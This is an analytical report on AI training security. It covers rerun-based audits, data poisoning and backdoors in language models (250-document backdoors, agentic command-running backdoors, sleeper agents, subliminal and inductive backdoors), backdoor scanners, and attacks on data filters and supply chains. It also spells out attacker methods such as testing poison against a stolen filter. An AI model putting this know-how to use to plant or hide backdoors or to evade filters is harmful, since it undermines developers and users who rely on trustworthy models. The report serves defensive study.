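Choi and colleagues made forgery harder by tying the seed to the data. They hash every training document, combine the hashes with a short random number, and hash the result to get the seed. Changing one bit of one document reshuffles the whole dataset, so a trainer cannot look at the order and then craft a document to push the weights in a chosen direction. They also found that a model briefly fits its most recent training data unusually well, which lets a verifier test whether each checkpoint really followed from the data listed for it. These tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training when they use 1 percent of the data.

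The tests work on the data the trainer declares, so they cannot reveal a secret addition. Rerunning a segment of training can, and in an experiment with a small language model it exposed an extra 5 percent of data from a different source. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would still go undetected. This gap is serious because 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor.

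*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) targets backdoors by having a supervisor check a developer's work after every training step. The supervisor reruns only the model's last layers, which is about three times faster than the step itself. The method caught poisoning in models of up to 1.5 billion weights when at least 10 percent of a batch was poisoned. But large training runs use large batches, and in a batch of 4.7 million tokens, all 250 poisoned documents together would make up only about 6 percent.

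### Exact reruns

If rerunning the training reproduces the weights bit for bit, the auditor doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences, which a forger could exploit. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this by calculating at a higher precision than the final weights need, then rounding. Two GPUs may still round a borderline number in opposite directions, so the trainer logs those decisions and the auditor copies them. This produced identical weights on three types of GPU, though the largest model had only 117 million weights. The trainer and auditor also each keep their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the top hashes differ, a binary search finds the first point where the two runs disagree, which would take about 17 comparisons for a run with 81,000 saved steps.

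Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended exact reruns to a full pre-training run. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 data-centre GPUs for about a month, doing every sum in a fixed order. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can now rerun a single step on a consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. A single machine would take too long to repeat the whole run, so they plan to have many volunteers check different steps. If a step had used undisclosed training data, rerunning it with the published data would produce a mismatch.

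Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software, and the auditors depend on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic. A developer checking its own runs can avoid most of the slowdown, because it can rerun each step on the same type of chip that did the original work. Xia and colleagues did this when fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and all 2,100 steps they reran matched exactly. For the 7-billion-weight models, running time increased by 13 to 50 percent, depending on the length of the training texts. Nobody has yet published a comparable result for a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

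Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model generates its own training data as it goes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this rules out fixing a random data order in advance, and that researchers have done few experiments on these methods. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that two teams have since extended work on exact outputs to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

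### How much to rerun

Repeating everything would double the computing bill, so auditors usually take a sample. If a run has N steps, k of them are bad and the auditor checks s at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Xia and colleagues work this out for 10 checks in a run of 200 steps. The chance is 41 percent if ten steps are bad, 23 percent if five are, and only 5 percent if there is just one.

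Sampling is poorly suited to catching a careful tamperer. Someone who edits the weights once leaves a single bad step, because every later step is a correct calculation from the altered weights. Sampling is much better suited to catching a contractor who regularly skips work, which leaves many bad steps.

Auditors can improve their odds of catching tampering by concentrating on training steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. When Xia and colleagues tampered with the learning rate, this approach cut audit time by 49 or 67 percent compared with random sampling. When they skipped some updates instead, the bad steps did not look unusual, and the audit took 38 percent longer. In these comparisons, they also used the locations of the bad steps to set the number of checks, which a real auditor could not do.

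To check one training step, an auditor may have to rerun several earlier steps, starting from the last saved checkpoint. In one test, Xia and colleagues' audit was set to check ten steps of a 100-step run. It reached only eight of them before finding a violation, but still took 40 percent as long as the training.

More frequent checkpoints would shorten the reruns but take up more storage. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and each of the optimiser's two running averages takes the same space, a full checkpoint is 6 terabytes. Saving one at every step of a 100,000-step run would take 600,000 terabytes. Saving one every thousand steps would take 600 terabytes, but checking a step could then mean rerunning up to 1,000. Storing a 32-byte hash for every step adds only about 3 megabytes, so it makes sense to hash often and save full checkpoints less often.

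Cryptographic proofs might someday let an auditor verify training without rerunning it, but proving a whole training run is still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves claims about the finished checkpoint, such as its loss on texts the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. The proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This method could help an outsider check a model without seeing its weights, but a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's texts happened to include the trigger.

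Even an exact rerun of the training will not reveal poisoned documents in the declared data, because the auditor trains on the same documents and gets the same poisoned weights.

### Keeping old checkpoints

Saved checkpoints are useful even if nobody reruns the training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing the model at every checkpoint and keeping signed records of the results. If a developer later discovers a backdoor, it can test the old checkpoints to find out when the behaviour appeared. With 100 checkpoints, a binary search needs about seven tests, assuming the behaviour persisted once it started. The developer can then examine data and staff activity from that period, and restart training from the last clean checkpoint.

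Old checkpoints may also help auditors detect secret loyalties. A model might have picked up such a loyalty before it was capable enough to conceal it, so an auditor could have a better chance of finding it in an earlier version than in the finished model. This is plausible, but published evidence has not established it, and it would not work if the attacker added the loyalty at the very end of training. Still, methods for detecting hidden behaviour are immature, and a developer that deletes its checkpoints cannot re-examine them when better methods are available.

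Keeping old checkpoints also gives the developer more copies to guard against theft, and those from late in training are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Encrypted, write-once storage with no network connection would help keep them both unaltered and secret, since nobody has to run an old checkpoint until there is an audit.

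## How can training data corrupt a model that no intruder has touched?

An attacker can corrupt a model without entering the developer's network, by publishing text that the developer later collects and trains on. The finished weights will pass every hash and signature check, because they are exactly what the training run produced.

### Public data and private data

Pre-training data comes largely from the open web, so anyone can try to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne call this tactic "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot tell whether the developer will collect a poisoned page, whether the page will get past the filters, or whether the model will learn what the attacker intended. Later training may also weaken the effect of poison introduced this early.

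Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider at the developer or at a company that supplies the data. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably also vet this data less strictly, because they expect poisoned data from the internet more than from their own staff. Outsiders can still poison the data if the developer trains on user feedback. A group of users could coax slanted answers out of a model and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

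### What 250 documents did

Researchers used to assume that poisoning a model required control of a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

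The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning the model. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

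Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the study's findings hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety guardrails than ones that produce gibberish.

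### Backdoors that take actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then put each model through a full post-training process, using only clean data, to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer.

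The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the attacker's command on 92.7 percent of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters in text attached to the request, it did so on 10.5 percent. These rates are high partly because the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if it worked once, but a real attacker would also get many tries if the trigger kept turning up. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

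This attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text by the paper's figures, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the rare-string trigger, training one model at each dose. About 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 0.8 percent, and 2,500 documents gave 1.4 percent. A smaller dose should not work better, so the difference is probably noise, and these runs show only that a faint effect can survive. The figure of 250 documents applies to a backdoor that produces gibberish, and nobody yet knows how many documents a reliable and dangerous one would need.

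### Getting the documents into a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment left on a web page would end up in a training set. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the comments on pages already collected by a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk.

The researchers found comment sections on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented dataset. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 0.13 percent of the pages an attacker tried would add a planted comment to the data. The attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to add 250 documents, and about 385 million to add the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues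 used.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts every page without a comment section as a failed attempt, but an attacker could skip those pages. By the same figures, 250 documents would then take only about 6,300 comments, provided the crawler returned to all the pages. But many sites may block automated comments, and leading developers may use stricter filters than those used for Dolma 3.

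Some image datasets are easier to poison because they list web addresses instead of storing the images, so someone who buys a lapsed address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work showing that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of one such public dataset, LAION-400M, for about $60. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements would not work as a way to poison training data, because the text that crawlers save leaves out the content of the ads.

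### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents had about the same effect on models of every size. Those documents make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so attacking a large model takes fewer of them than people had thought, but no fewer than attacking a small one. Banerjee and Aarne cite this experiment as part of their evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, but it does not show that. Souly and colleagues do argue that attacks get easier with scale, because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more openings. However, a model could have more openings without being any more susceptible to the poisoned data that gets in.

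Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons fine-tuning data to make a model favour a chosen public figure. Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company to a rival, such as Boeing to Airbus.

| Experiment | Model sizes (weights) | What happened as models got larger |
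| --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents worked about equally well |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Success rose from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 percent with the file-path trigger |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | The share of the effect left after clean fine-tuning fell from about 40 to under 15 percent |
| *Phantom Transfer* | 4 to 27 billion | The attack worked for more of the 30 figures, but results were noisy |

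Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here that larger models are more vulnerable, because they trained all three model sizes on the same amount of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues' larger models were trained on more poisoned data than the small ones and still lost more of the effect. One guess is that larger models may be better at retaining a specific rule about a trigger but lose a vague preference more easily during fine-tuning. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than a leading one.

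### How much a good filter helps

Banerjee and Aarne use a worked example to argue that data filters need extraordinary accuracy. They start from 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, which is about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches a share r of the poison, the attacker has to supply

tokens needed = 287,000 / (1 − r)

A filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned tokens therefore raises the number an attacker needs a thousandfold, to about 287 million. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in all. The attacker would need to supply only 0.00029 percent of those tokens, or 0.000029 percent if the filter caught 99 percent.

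The assumed document length is too low. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which would raise the total to 420 million tokens. This hardly affects the argument, which depends more on the other assumptions.

The example extrapolates from a 13-billion-weight model to one with almost 400 times the weights and training text. Its document count also comes from a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, tested on models that the researchers never put through post-training. If a useful backdoor needs a hundred times as many documents, the attacker's task is a hundred times larger.

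The formula treats each document's chance of being caught as independent of the others, but real filters look for patterns. If an attacker writes all the documents in one style, a filter may well catch all of them or none. An attacker who has learned how the filter works could succeed with the original 250 documents, which is one reason to keep filters secret.

Finally, the example assumes that the filter never flags clean text, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. If it wrongly flagged one clean token in a thousand, it would remove 100 billion clean tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones, or about 350 for every poisoned one. Losing a random 0.1 percent of the data would probably do the model little harm, but a filter's mistakes aren't random. A filter that looks for backdoors in code, for instance, might remove much of the best writing on computer security.

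The tiny percentages also make the filter look less useful than it is. A filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents forces the attacker to place 250,000 of them instead of 250. Placing that many is considerably harder, and someone is more likely to notice.

### Poison that looks harmless

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to do something harmful, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers have since had some success with more specialised methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one of these, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the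 trigger.

The training examples in *Sleeper Agents* contained the trigger in plain text, which a filter could find. Banerjee describes two later discoveries in which the training data has no such clue. One is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data. Researchers prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

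With an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to act like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals. In another, training on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography led a model to adopt a broadly malicious Hitler persona.

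*Phantom Transfer* is even harder to filter out. Banerjee and Aarne report that a language model used as a judge could not identify the poisoned examples, even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. The attack also worked across model families, since Google's Gemma 3 models learned from data that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting any of these kinds of poison. All of them involve fine-tuning data, though, which is harder for an outsider to tamper with.

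### Disputed cases in released models

The best-known claim of real poisoning concerns Pliny the Liberator, a researcher who publishes prompts that get models to drop their safety rules, known as jailbreaks. Banerjee and Aarne state that in 2025 Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote.

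Banerjee's earlier essay describes a similar effect in Grok 4, where a short command containing Pliny's name was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent. Grok 4 had trained on posts from X, which were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. This explanation fits poorly with the later account of DeepSeek R1 as a deliberate attack.

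The evidence that training data caused either effect is circumstantial. A proper test would compare the model with one trained without Pliny's text, which only a developer could realistically do. A chatbot with web search might also retrieve a jailbreak while answering, without having learned it in training. Training data is still a plausible explanation for the Grok case, and if it is the right one, an attacker could deliberately imitate the accident.

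The evidence that Russia's Pravda network has corrupted models is weaker. The network consists of about 150 websites that have published millions of articles, apparently for AI crawlers to collect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, warned that chatbots were repeating the network's claims, but it did not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. A preliminary study by other researchers found disinformation in only 5 percent of chatbot responses. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost entirely on narrow topics with little reliable coverage, which suggests that they were finding the sites through web search because better sources were lacking. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through training.

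### Protecting the datasets

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and collection time of all pre-training data, and logging every filter and edit the developer later applies. If a backdoor is later discovered, investigators can trace suspicious documents to their source and look for others from the same place. Graf and colleagues suggest using such records before training as well. A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and could compare copies of a page from different dates to find recently added text.

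Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering data after the developer has saved it. Banerjee and Aarne would combine it with two-person approval for changes to a dataset, copies in several locations and regular hash checks. These measures stop an intruder or insider from adding poisoned data after collection, but they preserve any that was already there.

A reliable record of the data makes another check possible. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. Processing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so the check would add about a third to the computation used for training, not counting the work of generating and judging any answers. It would also probably miss an inductive backdoor, because the trigger need not appear anywhere in the data.

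The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires a company to hold all external data in a staging area, physically separate from its internal systems, until automated screening clears it. Anything suspicious is quarantined for human review. The rule covers prompts, code, images and test sets as well as training text, since an attacker could hide malicious content in any of them.

People could not review every quarantined document at the scale of the filter example. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would put about 87 million documents in quarantine. At one document a minute, a full-time reviewer would get through about 120,000 a year, so reviewing them all would take more than 700 people a full year. The draft allows a company to review only a sample, as long as it is large enough to test how well the screening works. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening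 is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and call for more research.

Developers need to label synthetic data with the name of the model that wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne advise particular care with text from the model that the developer is training, because of subliminal learning. The results of *Phantom Transfer* suggest that text from other companies' models needs the same care. If a developer finds that a model was compromised, it can use the labels to identify everything that model wrote and which later models trained on it, although the labels cannot show that the text is clean.

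### Searching the finished model for backdoors

In 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. It makes use of three common features of backdoored models:

- They tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and the right prompts can make them reproduce fragments, including the trigger.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and often makes its output unusually predictable.
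- Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string.

The scanner first extracts memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable on six models with backdoors for writing insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of them.

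Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still pass all thirteen about 5 percent of the time. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, but the attacks that worry security specialists most don't fit that description well.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoored model will leak its poisoned examples. The backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model, and only one related to the backdoor. They let the model write freely, whereas Microsoft's scanner prompts it with special formatting markers to bring out memorised text, so this did not test the full scanner. But the result suggests that a trigger based on a theme or tone is harder to recover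 than a fixed string.

A monitor can also watch for a backdoor activating. In controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to predict misbehaviour almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run, because no developer can guarantee clean data and every harmful command must pass through the same point.

### Why inspection has a limit

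Better scanners will not solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In both, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key that lets them change how the model classifies any input by altering that input slightly.

The first result covers any classifier, but assumes that the inspector can only send it inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model changes its answer when the signature is valid. The inspector would in effect have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and forging one is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Someone who could examine the model itself might notice the added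 check.

In the second result, no efficient test can tell whether the model has a backdoor, even if the inspector has the complete model and all its training data. The proof applies to a simpler type of model than today's language models, and it does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. An outsider who poisons web pages could not use this method, because it requires control of the training process. The theorem does mean that even a skilled inspector who finds nothing cannot, in general, guarantee that a finished model is clean.

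Checking the training process can expose the second kind of backdoor. The dishonest trainer follows the training procedure on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. If those numbers must come from a seed that the trainer did not choose, an auditor can repeat the training and find that the weights do not match.

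## Why are training code, data filters and research ideas harder to protect than weights?

An auditor who repeats a training run has to trust the training code and the filters that selected the data. A developer can't restrict access to these as tightly as it can for finished weights, because engineers read and edit them every day. The ideas behind them are even harder to contain, because researchers still remember them when they leave work.

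### Ideas in code, chats and memory

A new training technique is usually spread across code, chat threads and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer can reduce the number of places, but probably not to one. They also see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is so compact that someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call.

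Limits on outgoing data help protect weights because weights are large, but they are almost useless for protecting training code, data filters and research ideas, which are much smaller. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, a 2-terabyte model would take 185 days to leak, while a two-page description of a training technique, at about 5 kilobytes, would take 0.04 seconds.

Stolen weights are ready to run, but a stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief who lacks these might still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

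### How attackers could get them

RAND's July 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. It takes 38 of them from the earlier report on weights, and the other six are new:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing an employee out in a friendly conversation
- getting information from former employees
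- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights

Most of these methods would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but they can work well for stealing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

Hidden microphones are a concern for AI companies too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Several former employees said they were not surprised. Some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

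A company's own AI tools can also leak its secrets. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest code from projects that the engineer using it has no permission to open. Fortune (2026) reported that intelligence agencies face a similar dilemma, because giving an assistant enough secret material to be useful also makes it dangerous.

RAND's list draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 participants, half of whom contributed remotely, and on interviews with eight experts. The experts judged which attacks each of five classes of attacker could carry out. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They were most worried about attacks that work through people.

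These are informed opinions, but outsiders can't examine them closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix covers a different subject. Only one participant is listed as an expert in AI research, although researchers would bear much of the burden of the stricter measures.

### A weight level first, then more

RAND sets out five insight security levels, which match the five Security Levels for weights and assume the same classes of attacker. The insight measures supplement a suitable Security Level for the weights of the models concerned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a developer that protected its research notes but not its weights could still give away some of its ideas.

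A developer might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. The insight level cannot be higher than the weight level, because each insight level includes the measures from the matching weight level.

This makes securing weights a necessary first step for keeping ideas secret, but RAND's report doesn't establish the same for integrity.

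### Dividing up what people know

The higher levels mainly add compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive information into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need. This limits how much an attacker can learn from any one person or computer. Compartmentalisation begins informally at level 2.

| Insight level | How the developer divides its knowledge | Some other measures it adds |
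| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists, enforced by software | No personal devices or USB drives, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, no Wi-Fi in secure facilities, remote work only from approved sites |
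| 5 | Separate facilities and staff for the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on insights, travel restrictions, possibly on-site housing |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has developed a recipe for training with much less computing power, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different data mixtures.

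With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 1, the company's systems are better secured, but Chen can still read all of the other team's files. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who summarizes the part she needs.

At level 3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two compartments triggers an alert. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a designated place.

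A spy in Chen's position would learn much less at level 5 than with no compartments. But from level 2 up, Chen has to rely on a summary that she can't check against the recipe. If the summary contained a mistake or someone had deliberately altered it, she might choose the wrong data without knowing why.

### Disagreement over the cost

The experts agreed that protecting insights requires compartments and careful attention to insiders. They also largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which are mostly ordinary good practice. They disagreed about whether measures that would slow down research or change a company's culture were worth the expense, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive.

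The experts also disagreed about physical defences such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Most of those with an intelligence background considered these essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or good value.

Whether an insight justifies Level 5 protection depends partly on how long it stays valuable. If rivals keep halving the computing power they need about every eight months, a secret technique that halves training costs gives a lead of about that long. Level 5 facilities can take years to build, so one such technique would not justify them. The case would be stronger if a company expected a steady stream of these techniques, or one that made a dangerous capability much easier to build.

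### Filters that attackers know or control

A data filter has to be both secret and intact. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their passwords. The officers study the company's filter, work out what kinds of data it lets through, and fill public code repositories with poisoned material of that kind. The company then collects the material and trains a coding model on it.

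An attacker who steals the data filter can test poisoned documents against it in private. If the filter catches 99.9 percent of them, the attacker can run 250,000 drafts through the stolen copy and publish only the 250 or so that pass, instead of publishing them all and risking detection. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that an attacker might use this kind of trial and error to give a model a secret loyalty.

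Some filters are themselves AI models. They process trillions of tokens, so they have to use little compute per token and are likely to be small, which makes them easier to steal than the model they protect. An attacker could copy a 1-gigabyte filter over a 1-megabit-per-second link in a little over two hours.

An attacker who can change the data filter doesn't need to craft data that evades it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two methods. In a swap attack, the attacker replaces the approved filter with a less accurate one. In a degradation attack, the attacker interferes with the filter's development, for example by poisoning its training data, so that the company approves a filter that is already bad. A hash check would catch the swapped filter but not the degraded one, because the degraded filter is the file the company approved.

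They propose requiring several people to approve each update, keeping a tamper-proof log of changes, and testing the filter by mixing known malicious documents into the incoming data and checking that the filter removes them.

The test needs many planted documents. If tampering reduces a filter's catch rate from 99.9 to 99 percent, ten times as much poison gets through. But with only 100 planted documents, the weakened filter would still catch all of them about 37 percent of the time. With 1,000, the company should expect about ten misses instead of one, which is much easier to notice. The company also has to remove any planted documents that get through, or the test could poison the model.

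Even a large test could miss a selective attack. Someone could put a backdoor in the filter by training it to work normally except on documents with a particular mark. The filter would then catch all the planted samples and still let the attacker's documents through. The company could look for this by running the previous version of the filter on the same data and examining whatever only the new version accepts. That would roughly double the computation needed for filtering, and a genuine improvement to the filter would also produce many harmless differences to check.

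### Training code and documents about values

Training code determines which data the model trains on, how often each source is used and which answers earn a reward. A small edit could make the code skip the filter for one source, or give higher scores to answers that favour a particular company. As with poisoned data, an auditor who reran the training with the same altered code would not detect the change. Someone has to check the code itself, through code review and signed builds.

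An attacker might also just want to slow the developer down. Banerjee and Aarne consider it quite plausible that a state would plant bugs or inefficiencies in training systems, especially during a US-China arms race, though they exclude such attacks from their analysis. A subtle inefficiency could be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, since research code changes often and many experiments fail anyway.

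A saboteur might be able to corrupt training code without touching it directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which researchers poisoned the training data of code-completion tools. The tools then suggested weak encryption in situations the researchers had chosen, with no loss of overall accuracy. A coding assistant compromised in a similar way could introduce flaws into an AI company's training code.

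Some developers also write a document that describes the values and behaviour they want from a model, and use it in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. A model may use such a document to write training examples or judge answers, so one altered sentence could affect thousands of examples. Secrecy matters much less for this document than for a filter. Publishing it lets outsiders read and object to it, but they also need some assurance that the company trained on the published version, without private additions.

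### Fewer spies, fewer reviewers

Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing work on data filters among separate teams so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system. For example, one team might detect spam while another looks for hidden messages. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that teams that can't share knowledge may build worse filters, and that the few people who do understand the whole system gain a lot of power.

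Compartmentalisation leaves few people who understand more than one stage of the data pipeline, and only they can spot certain kinds of tampering. Suppose the team that filters spam starts removing unusual characters from documents, and another team's detector relies on those characters to find hidden messages. Each team's own tests would still pass. Someone who understood both stages might see the problem immediately, but one of the few people with that knowledge could be the attacker.

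A developer can ease this conflict by setting read and change permissions separately. It makes sense to let many engineers read most training code but require several approvals to change it. Fewer people should be able to read a data filter, but at least two should understand each stage well enough to question a change. A separate team could test the complete filter with planted samples without seeing how it works.

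One of RAND's level 5 security rules weakens a level 4 safeguard. At level 4, people in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate duties, so that a temporary replacement has a chance to notice something wrong. But at level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments can't work in any others, so the replacement will usually come from the same small group.

Companies face a similar conflict over outside reviewers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for their trade secrets. An evaluator could examine sensitive code under a confidentiality agreement and still publish a general verdict on whether the company's controls work. If the company can also block that verdict, the public has to rely on the company's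 own assurance that nobody has tampered with the model.

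## Which software supply-chain practices carry over to AI development?

Ordinary software companies also have to show that nobody has tampered with their products, and they have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers have. Most programs contain code from many outside projects and pass through several people and machines before reaching the user. Security specialists call this sequence the software supply chain, and an attacker can tamper with the program at almost any point along it.

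In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had put a backdoor into updates of a network management program from the US company SolarWinds. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes backdoors across thousands of companies and the US government. The intruders added their code during the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, so SolarWinds' source code looked clean and the company signed the bad updates as usual.

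XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions and became a maintainer, then in 2024 released versions with a backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Part of the malicious build script was in the release archive but missing from the public source code.

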